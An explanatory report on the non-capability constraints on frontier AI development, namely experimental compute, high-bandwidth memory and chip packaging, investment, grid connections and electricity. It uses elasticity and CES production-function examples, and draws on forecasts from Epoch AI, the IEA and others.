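# Which inputs constrain advanced AI when capability is no longer scarce

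## What does it mean for capability to stop being the scarce factor?

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them using very large amounts of computing power, electricity, data and skilled labour. For most of the field's history, AI's own capability limited what people could do with it. A program that could not follow a proof was no use to a mathematician, however many copies there were. As models improve, capability stops being the limit for some tasks, and something else becomes scarce, such as chips, a grid connection, laboratory time or a regulator's approval.

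Capability here means what a model can do when given a task, regardless of whether anyone actually uses it. A model can be very capable and still change little.

### Building and running a frontier model

Most of a model's ability comes from pretraining. Developers train a large neural network on an enormous amount of text and other data, adjusting it until it predicts that data well. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. In post-training, developers then train the network further on chosen examples and on practice tasks with scored answers, so that it follows instructions and works through problems. After that, the company runs the finished model for customers and its own staff.

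Each stage uses computing power, or "compute". Training compute goes into building a model. Experimental compute goes into testing research ideas, usually on smaller models that are never sold. Inference compute runs finished models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final runs for released models. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts on going public. The error bars are wide, and these are shares of spending. The final runs' share of the actual computation is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Still, when a laboratory's researchers run short of compute, they mostly lack compute for experiments.

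Inference has recently become a research input too, because models now write much of the code for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

Electricity powers the chips, which also need fast memory and fast connections to one another. Developers use data in both pretraining and post-training, and they now generate some of it with models. Researchers decide which ideas to test. Institutions (firms, courts, hospitals, planning boards, safety regulators) decide whether a data centre gets built, whether a company may release a model, and whether anyone changes how they work because of it. Those decisions also affect development because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, even minor frictions in deploying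 models slow revenue growth, and revenue helps pay for the next round of compute.

Better methods reduce the training compute that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of that requirement. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled, which is equivalent to having three times as many chips. Researchers call the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute". Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which takes post-training into account, gives a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The interval is wide because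 companies rarely publish their training compute, and much of the measured gain may come from better data instead of better algorithms.

The pace may have changed since those estimates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes log-perplexity figures that OpenAI released for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Since early 2026 it has fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs and better methods both lower log-perplexity, so the figures alone cannot show how much of the change is due to algorithmic efficiency.

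Algorithmic efficiency is also less separate from compute than its definition suggests. Earlier work estimated that it improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations of that period one at a time. Even after adding others from the literature, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scales. Much of the rest seems to depend on scale. In one of their comparisons, which Epoch AI recounts, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small run, and 26 times as efficient in a run with thirty times the compute. A laboratory that stopped adding chips might therefore also gain less from its new ideas.

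### A marginal test for bottlenecks

An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used this example in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), and proposed thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way.

The example contains a usable test for bottlenecks, which is to increase each input slightly in turn, hold the others fixed, and measure how much a chosen outcome changes. The bottleneck is the input whose increase changes the outcome most, while increases in the others would add little. Chips and researchers come in different units, so the comparison has to use what economists call elasticity, the percentage change in the outcome when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more compute would speed up a laboratory's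 progress by 0.7%, and 1% more researchers would speed it up by 0.2%, then compute is the tighter limit, although more researchers would still help.

Nobody can run this experiment cleanly on a whole company, but budgets give some evidence of the result. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a firm minimizes the cost of what it produces, and doubling every input would double output, then each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. A firm that spends 60% of its research budget on compute is behaving as if compute had an elasticity of 0.6. This method works least well for institutional limits, because a company cannot buy 1% more regulatory approval.

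*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses a stricter definition from the economist Pascual Restrepo, which concerns the very long run. Under this definition, a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without bound only when the amount of that task, or the extra output from one more unit of it, also grows without bound. A task can meet that definition and still be plentiful today. Restrepo's definition is therefore suited to asking whether runaway growth is possible, while the marginal test is suited to identifying current constraints.

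### Three outcomes, with different limits

The bottleneck for AI depends on which outcome we are considering. Three outcomes matter most here: the speed of AI progress, the effects of AI on the economy and science, and whether a developer can release a model safely.

The speed of AI progress depends on compute, data, researchers and, increasingly, help from existing models. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities are enough for models to improve algorithms, which in turn produce better models, so AI progress could accelerate while the rest of the economy barely changes.

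The effect of AI on science varies a great deal by field. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a collection of tasks, some done by machines and some by people, with a fixed budget that the laboratory can move between them. In a field where machines account for a third of spending and tasks depend on one another fairly strongly, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25 if the machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do. If AI could do only half of those machine tasks, with microscopes, buildings and particle accelerators making up the rest, the factor would be 1.44. The number of human tasks that AI can take over matters much more. With infinitely productive machines, taking over a quarter of the human tasks gives a factor of 4, and taking over 90% gives 225. Very capable AI could therefore speed up pure mathematics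 and software design enormously, because they consist almost entirely of thinking, but it might speed up drug development only modestly, because that involves many experiments on cells, animals and people.

Safe release depends on things like reliable tests, protection against theft and misuse, and time for people to act on what the tests find. Adding capability can make safe release harder. Cunningham and colleagues note that sudden jumps in capability leave less time to put safeguards in place. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that a weak link in a chain of dependent tasks delays the economic benefits of AI, since everything waits for it. The same structure may bring the risks forward, because an attacker needs to break only one link to do serious damage.

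For a given outcome, a scenario is capability-limited if better models would change the outcome more than an increase in any other input would. It is non-capability-limited if the models suffice and some other input decides the outcome. This is hard to test in practice because capability has no natural unit, so "1% more capability" means little. A workable test compares the next generation of models with a realistic addition to another input, such as another year's growth in chips or twice as many clinical trial sites.

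The answer can also differ between tasks that look alike. Cunningham and colleagues report, from developers' own documentation in 2026, that models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for optimization problems in AI research, yet had low pass rates on complex debugging. Debugging still needed better models. So it makes little sense to say the whole world has passed from one scenario to the other.

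### Complements, substitutes and a worked example

How much a fixed input holds back an abundant one depends on whether the two are complements or substitutes. Complements are of little use without each other, like planes and pilots. Substitutes can stand in for each other, like two brands of chip. Most pairs lie somewhere between, and economists often describe them with a constant-elasticity production function:

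Y = [a L^r + (1 − a) K^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, L and K are the two inputs, and a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on L. The parameter r determines how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). When r is negative, this elasticity is below one, so the inputs are complements and the scarcer one limits output.

L is intelligence, meaning the total thinking that people and AI systems supply, and K is something that cannot grow quickly, such as chips or laboratory space. Suppose a = 0.5, K stays at 1 and L rises from 1 to 100. Output starts at 1 whatever the value of r. If r = −0.4, 100^(−0.4) is 0.158, the average of 0.158 and 1 is 0.579, and output rises to 0.579^(−2.5), or 3.9. As L grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and output approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(−2.5), or 5.7.

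| r | Elasticity of substitution | Output at L = 100 | Ceiling as L grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 (limiting case) | 1 | 10 | none |
| 1 | infinite | 50.5 | none |

So in the rows where r is negative, a hundredfold increase in intelligence multiplies output by between two and six. At the start, 1% more of either input raises output by about 0.5%. At L = 100 and r = −0.4, 1% more intelligence adds about 0.14%, while 1% more of the fixed input, K, adds about 0.86%. Doubling intelligence to 200 would raise output from 3.9 to 4.3. Doubling K instead would raise it to 7.0, which is more than any amount of intelligence could produce with the original K.

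Some evidence supports the row with r = −1. With equal weights, the formula is then the harmonic mean, the same kind of average as in Amdahl's law, which gives how much faster a computer system runs when only part of it speeds up. Benjamin Jones cites estimates across hundreds of scientific and technical fields that centre near −1, though they come from differences in the people on research teams, not in the machines. There is also some historical evidence for strong complements. A desktop computer now has 100 million times the transistors that people had in the 1970s, as Charles Jones observes, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

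The −0.4 row corresponds roughly to an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, use this estimate to model intelligence working alongside physical production, and find that the returns to intelligence level off. A meal, for example, needs both a cook and a recipe, and the recipe can only be improved so much. In their model, the returns would not level off if physical and intelligence products were substitutes.

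These figures become less reliable as L grows. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that in the underlying studies the ratio of labour to capital often varies by a factor of only about two, so applying their results to a hundredfold change, let alone a millionfold one, extrapolates far beyond the data. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. And given time, people reorganise production around whatever has become abundant, which pushes r towards zero. For AI research itself, the evidence does not settle the sign of r. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that labour and compute are substitutes under one specification and complements under another. The differences between rows matter less early on. At L = 10, output is about 2.8 for r = −0.2 and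 1.8 for r = −1, and the forecasts diverge widely only after L has grown by several more factors of ten.

### Why the limit moves

Several inputs limit an outcome together more often than a single bottleneck does. At the start of the worked example, both inputs had an elasticity of 0.5, so neither was the sole bottleneck. Output depends on the scarcest input alone only in the extreme case, as r falls towards minus infinity.

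Cunningham and colleagues give an example from model training. Suppose a training run takes 100 hours, 50 in each of two processes, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that process ten times faster cuts the run to 55 hours, but making it a thousand times faster only cuts it to just over 50. The early gains are large, and then progress stalls until someone speeds up the other process. They call this a growth spurt, and it is a reason to be careful about extrapolating from a year of rapid progress.

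*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds a slower version of the same pattern in simulations of the whole economy. Automation speeds up growth, but the tasks people still perform limit output, and growth explodes only once machines perform all of them.

Inputs also depend on each other directly, which makes it harder to "hold the others fixed". More chips need more electricity, and new algorithms may need larger training runs to be useful. A teaching calculator from Stanford treats the supply of compute as a chain of chips, memory bandwidth, energy and network connections, which grows only as fast as its slowest part. If chip production speeds up, energy becomes the constraint, and if energy supply speeds up too, memory does. This is a deliberate and acknowledged simplification, since several of these can limit supply at once and the constraints differ between regions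 with and without cheap power. But it explains how an extra chip can be very valuable one year and sit unused the next for lack of a power line.

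## How fast can the supply of computing power grow?

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that analysts use as a unit for adding up different kinds of chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025. Supply can probably keep growing two- to threefold a year as long as companies keep raising their spending. Much faster growth would be hard because the scarcest parts come from a handful of factories that take years to expand.

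### From an order to a working chip

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the leading AI chips. Nvidia's products make up over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These companies rely on others to manufacture the chips. A designer can take on more orders without building anything, so the physical limits on supply begin with manufacturing.

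In wafer fabrication, a factory prints the circuits that do the arithmetic onto discs of silicon, about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of this work at the most advanced level. Epoch AI estimates that the four AI chip designers used only about 12% of advanced wafers in 2025. Phones, PCs and networking equipment used much of the rest, so an AI company that needed more wafers could outbid other customers for them.

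That cushion is shrinking, because Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, use TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process. *AI“芯片荒”蔓延，或成中美科技角力“最大变量”* (2026), published in May by the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were already running above 100% of capacity and that customers had booked its 2-nanometre lines until 2028. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC can upgrade an existing factory in about two years, much of which is spent waiting for machines from the Dutch supplier ASML. Building a new factory takes four to five years.

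Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. Nvidia approved all three as suppliers for Rubin in June 2026, but TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites early estimates that SK Hynix still has 60–70% of the orders. Demand for HBM grows faster than the number of processors because each generation carries more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the earlier H200. HBM also takes three to four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, according to Huxiu, and the makers cut their investment in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI estimates that memory accounted for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components by the end of 2025.

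TSMC then joins the processor and the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, using a packaging process called CoWoS. This step limited supply most in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC's packaging capacity rose almost fivefold in two years, from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, much faster than anyone can build a leading-edge factory. The finished package also needs a substrate, the base that connects it to a circuit board. Wu (2026) reports in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment* that the substrate shortage has also shifted, from materials to production equipment.

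Finally, server makers fit the chips into racks, 72 to a rack in Nvidia's current design, and a cloud company installs the racks. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to go from delivery to first revenue in May 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year. Installation is therefore quick if a building with power is ready. Constructing the building usually takes one to two years, and connecting it to the grid can take longer.

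Memory is probably the tightest step in late 2026. Epoch AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, describes all three HBM suppliers as effectively sold out and expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. In October, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, still used projected HBM shipments to estimate how many AI chips the industry could produce, although their evidence for the bottleneck is from 2025. TSMC's steps are nearly as tight. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, reported in July that TSMC's advanced wafers and packaging were both still in short supply. More memory would raise chip output today, but probably only until 3-nanometre wafers ran out.

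### What the forecasts to 2030 assumed

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold each year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. In the table, 1e28 means 1 followed by 28 zeros.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
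|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across a network of US sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chips. Such a run would be about 10,000 times larger than the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which is roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The largest training run on public record, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, so 2e29 is still 400 times larger. If training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, closing that gap would take about four years from Grok 4's release in 2025, so a run of that size by 2030 still looks attainable, with little time to spare.

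More money does less to remove the latency limit than to remove the other limits. In each training step, data pass forward through the network's layers one after another, and corrections pass back the same way, before the next step can start. Extra chips let a developer process more text per step (a larger batch), which reduces the number of steps. But beyond a certain batch size, extra text improves the model less and less, and larger models need more steps in sequence. Because a run can last only so many months, this limits its size. The low end of Epoch AI's range for this limit is 15 times the 2e29 run, or about two more years of growth at the same pace. Beyond that, developers would need faster connections between chips, a different network layout or methods that work with larger batches.

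Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the successor study commissioned by Google DeepMind, took continued growth as its default forecast and examined why it might fail, whereas the earlier study assessed what was feasible. It projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time of writing, on clusters costing about $200 billion. It listed a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

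The study also explained how training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips. It projected that installed computing power would grow by a factor of 2.3 a year, and the largest training runs by a factor of four to five. A single run occupied only about 2.5% of the installed total, so developers could keep enlarging their runs for several years by taking a bigger share, though eventually there would be no more chips to take from other users.

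### Why larger projects take longer

Epoch AI's analysis of lead times, the delays between planning a project and deploying the resulting model, is more pessimistic. Investors do not know what a much larger model will earn. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI therefore expects investors to proceed in stages, perhaps spending ten times as much at each stage as at the last, and to see what the resulting products earn before they pay for the next stage.

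Each stage also takes longer than the last, because a larger project runs into slower kinds of construction:

| Investment in compute | What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
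| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Longer lead times slow growth because investors must wait longer for evidence about returns. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI lets the delays accumulate as the amount of compute grows, which moves the date to 2035. Adding the extra lead time only once would move it to about 2032, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases.

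The size of the effect is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a year per tenfold increase in one place and eight months in another, and calls four months plausible. Builders can sometimes go much faster than the table allows, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Investors might also learn to judge a model's value before its release instead of waiting for sales.

Spending has not slowed since then. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This growth is consistent with the argument, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies that began building earlier. They can expand without waiting for new capacity to be built only while they are small compared with the whole market.

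At the end of 2025, the two companies used about 15–20% of the world's working AI chips. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as factories increase chip output. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its investment every year, which it considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

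### How fast supply is growing now

Quarterly sales of new AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, they grew about sixfold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, by the end of July 2026, so the next few quarters will give better evidence of whether growth is slowing.

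The total stock of computing power has grown faster than new sales, at 3.3 times a year since 2022 by Stanford HAI's estimate. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth will eventually slow towards that rate.

Growth in raw computing power understates growth in the work chips can do. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Li reports that compute capacity, counted in operations per second, grew 2.6 times in the year to November 2026. The capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6 times over the same period. An average unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

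Much of the difference probably comes from memory. A model first processes the whole prompt at once, and arithmetic speed limits this stage. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token, so memory speed limits this stage. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives an example in which Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, runs on one rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. With B users at once, the arithmetic takes 1.5 × B milliseconds and the memory transfers take 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds. These can overlap, so the total time is the longer of the two.

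All the users share the fixed 869 milliseconds. With 100 users, the rack takes 919 milliseconds and produces about 109,000 tokens a second. With 870 users, it takes about 1,305 milliseconds and produces about 667,000 tokens a second, a sixfold increase on the same chips before allowing for losses in real systems. Beyond about 870 users, arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding users only makes everyone wait longer. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the limit comes at about 130 users.

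Developers can also get more from a rack through speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. This multiplies output by 1.6 to 2. Newer chips also help because they move data faster. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips is growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, compared with 3.4 for their arithmetic capacity. Agents benefit most because they work with long prompts and return to them many times. NVIDIA advertises that its GB300 systems can run up to 20 times more agents per megawatt than the H200, though this is the vendor's best case on one benchmark. These gains depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the component in shortest supply.

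Demand has grown even faster than supply. The number of tokens that AI providers process has risen about tenfold a year, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' sessions use up their limits faster at peak hours. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, while use of its coding assistant surged. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans attributes the shortage in the first half of 2026 to sudden demand from a single use, software development. If so, growth in demand could slow once most programmers have adopted AI tools, or it could continue if other professions adopt them too.

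### Dividing compute between research and users

A chip that is serving users cannot run research experiments at the same time. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). R&D had a larger share in 2024. Most R&D compute goes to experiments, as Denain and Wu's figures showed.

OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates are 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for xAI. The ranges are wide, especially for DeepMind, because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

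When a company splits its chips evenly between research and serving customers, a jump in demand slows research at first but can help it later. The company can serve new customers immediately only by taking chips away from experiments. Those customers' payments help it rent more chips, but the new chips arrive months or years later. More efficient inference eases the conflict because the company needs fewer chips to serve the same customers.

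### Who pays, and what would happen if they stopped

Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Most of it comes from a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their investment has been growing about 70% a year, and chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that the computing power they can buy grows about 2.2 times a year, a little below the recent pace of sales.

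So far, these companies have paid for much of the construction with earnings from their existing businesses. But in June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five companies' combined investment would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to spend savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at the same rate, so their plans would depend more on the confidence of lenders and shareholders.

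The developers' revenue gives some support for those beliefs. Anthropic's was reportedly close to $45 billion a year by May 2026, up from $9 billion at the start of the year. The company was then spending about $6 billion a quarter on compute, so its revenue was nearly twice its compute bill. Compute spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic's compute commitments are about 13 times that quarter's annualized spending, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

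Evans doubts that high revenue will lead to lasting profit, and expects competition to push model developers towards selling a cheap commodity. If so, people could use AI more every year while the companies building it struggled to repay their investors.

A loss of confidence would slow the growth of compute without stopping it. Suppose investment had stayed at its 2025 level, when companies added about 13 million H100 equivalents to reach 20 million. With chips improving by 30% a year, the same money would buy about 17 million in 2026 and 22 million in 2027. If nobody retired old chips, the stock would grow by a factor of 1.9 to about 37 million in 2026, then by 1.6 to about 59 million in 2027, compared with a factor of three in 2025. A developer short of money would probably protect the chips that serve paying customers and cut its experiments, so research could slow more than the growth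 of the total stock.

The effect on factories would last longer. Memory makers lost heavily after expanding too much in earlier booms, which is one reason they and TSMC have been careful about adding capacity for AI. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the possibility that overcapacity will return after the current shortage. If investors lost confidence in 2027, chips could be plentiful for a while, but the factories that companies cancelled would be missing when demand recovered several years later.

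## Is electricity the tightest physical constraint?

In late 2026, electricity probably limits the world's total AI compute less than the shortage of memory chips does, but it often determines where developers can build data centres and when they can open them. Electricity could become the tighter limit once that shortage eases, perhaps in 2028.

A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of energy use, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of energy. A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will draw up to 1.2 GW, as much as 313,000 typical American family homes at peak, according to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026).

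### Three different shortages

People who say AI is running out of power may mean any of three things. A region may have too few power plants to meet peak demand. It may have enough plants, but no spare lines or substations to deliver the power to a new site. Or a developer may have permission to connect but still be waiting for equipment, such as a transformer (which changes the voltage) or a gas turbine.

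Gillett argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres and that the problem is connecting them. That is a fair description of today's delays, but a connection problem can become a generation problem because new power plants have to connect too. Mills (2026) reports in *The U.S. power grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck, Goldman warns* that about 2,600 GW of proposed American plants and storage projects are waiting to connect, more than twice the capacity already on the grid. Many of those projects will never be built, so the queue greatly overstates future supply, but the useful ones still have to wait with the rest.

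Power equipment is scarce everywhere. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's account of research by the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports waits of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025.

### Connecting a large site

The developer first asks the local utility or grid operator for a connection of a certain size. The operator models how the new load would change power flows across the network, including when demand is high or a line has failed. If the load would overload a line or a transformer, the operator specifies an upgrade. Someone then has to pay for the upgrade, order the parts and build it before the site can draw its full load.

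Much of the delay happens at the study stage. Operators generally take applications in the order they arrive, so a valuable project can wait behind several doubtful ones. Gillett adds that the studies follow rigid rules, under which an applicant gets no credit for being willing to cover its own power needs for short periods. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. A data centre's own wait can be shorter or longer. But a data centre takes only one to two years to build, so a power plant that applied on the day construction began could be connected three years after the data centre was ready.

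Data centres also make planning harder for the grid operator. They fill with servers gradually, and developers often ask for a bigger connection than they need at first. The operator may then reserve capacity that nobody uses for years, or build lines for a customer that never connects.

### Ways round the queue

The most direct way to avoid waiting for a grid connection is to generate power on site, usually with natural gas. The IEA's special report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, April 2026) estimates in its summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, that a site relying on its own gas plant must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it needs, because turbines break down and the load varies. Developers have proposed about 70 GW of on-site power, almost all of it in the United States, but only 5.6 GW is under construction. The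 agency expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030. It also doubts that on-site generation is always faster, since developers must wait for turbines instead.

Gas turbines also can't keep up with the fastest swings in a data centre's demand. The chips in a training cluster start and stop work together, so their demand can jump almost instantly. New Power's *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings* describes a case from the IEA's report in which one block of a data centre went from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. Diesel generators can't follow a swing that fast either, so the site needs batteries or similar equipment to absorb it. The IEA expects data centres to hold 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

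Those batteries can also help a site get onto the grid sooner. Operators size a network for its busiest hours, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. Under a "non-firm" connection, the operator may cut a site's supply when the grid is under strain, and the site then uses batteries or generators, or postpones some of its computing. This means fewer grid upgrades are needed before the site can connect. The IEA recommends such arrangements, although most data centres still want an ordinary connection.

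A developer can also build where power is easier to get. Chips that answer users' requests do not all need to be in one place, and Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. Some construction is moving abroad, and Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes Southeast Asia as a critical hub for AI infrastructure. China is used to expanding its power system quickly. Its electricity demand will grow by 5.5% in 2026, against nearly 2% in the United States, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). But building abroad carries its own risks, and the IEA notes that combatants have targeted data centres in conflict zones.

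### What the demand forecasts assume

The best-known forecast of the power needed for a single training run comes from a 2025 white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute. It takes the growth in training compute, four to five times a year, and divides it by two factors that reduce the power needed. Leading AI chips do about 40% more work per unit of energy each year, and training runs are getting longer, which spreads the computation over more days. Epoch AI expects the growth in run length to slow to 10–20% a year because developers do not want to wait. With middle values, the power needed grows about 2.8 times a year (4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15)), compared with 2.2 times historically. Starting from runs that drew a little over 100 megawatts, the forecast reaches 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030.

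The forecast estimates how much power the trend would require, but Epoch AI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply it. At the top of the range, one training run would draw nearly a third as much power as Britain uses at peak demand.

The IEA instead forecasts electricity use by all data centres, including those unrelated to AI. Its latest estimate, from *World Energy Outlook 2026* (published in November 2026), is roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 in the Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). This scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but does not assume that governments will meet all their pledges, as Simon Evans of Carbon Brief explains in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* (2026).

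| Forecast | What it measures | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI and EPRI, 2025 | Power for the largest training run | 4–16 GW |
| Epoch AI and EPRI, 2025 | Total AI power capacity, worldwide | Over 100 GW is plausible |
| IEA, April 2026 | Electricity used by all data centres in a year | 950 TWh (485 in 2025) |
| IEA, November 2026 | Electricity used by all data centres in a year | About 1,000 TWh |
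| Goldman Sachs, October 2026 | Power demand of all data centres | 170% above 2025 |

A thousand TWh a year is an average of 114 GW. Goldman Sachs forecasts growth of 170%, which is faster than the IEA expects. Applied to the IEA's figure for 2025, that growth would give about 1,300 TWh, although the two organizations may use different baselines. Goldman expects more than 60% of the growth to be in the United States.

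The IEA has already allowed for shortages in its lower figure, so that figure is not evidence that power will be plentiful. In its April report, the agency said that bottlenecks had made faster near-term growth less likely, despite booming investment. The plans are much larger. In some major markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole area now uses at its peak, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026). The agency also tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite, and Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, puts their projected capacity at around 50 GW.

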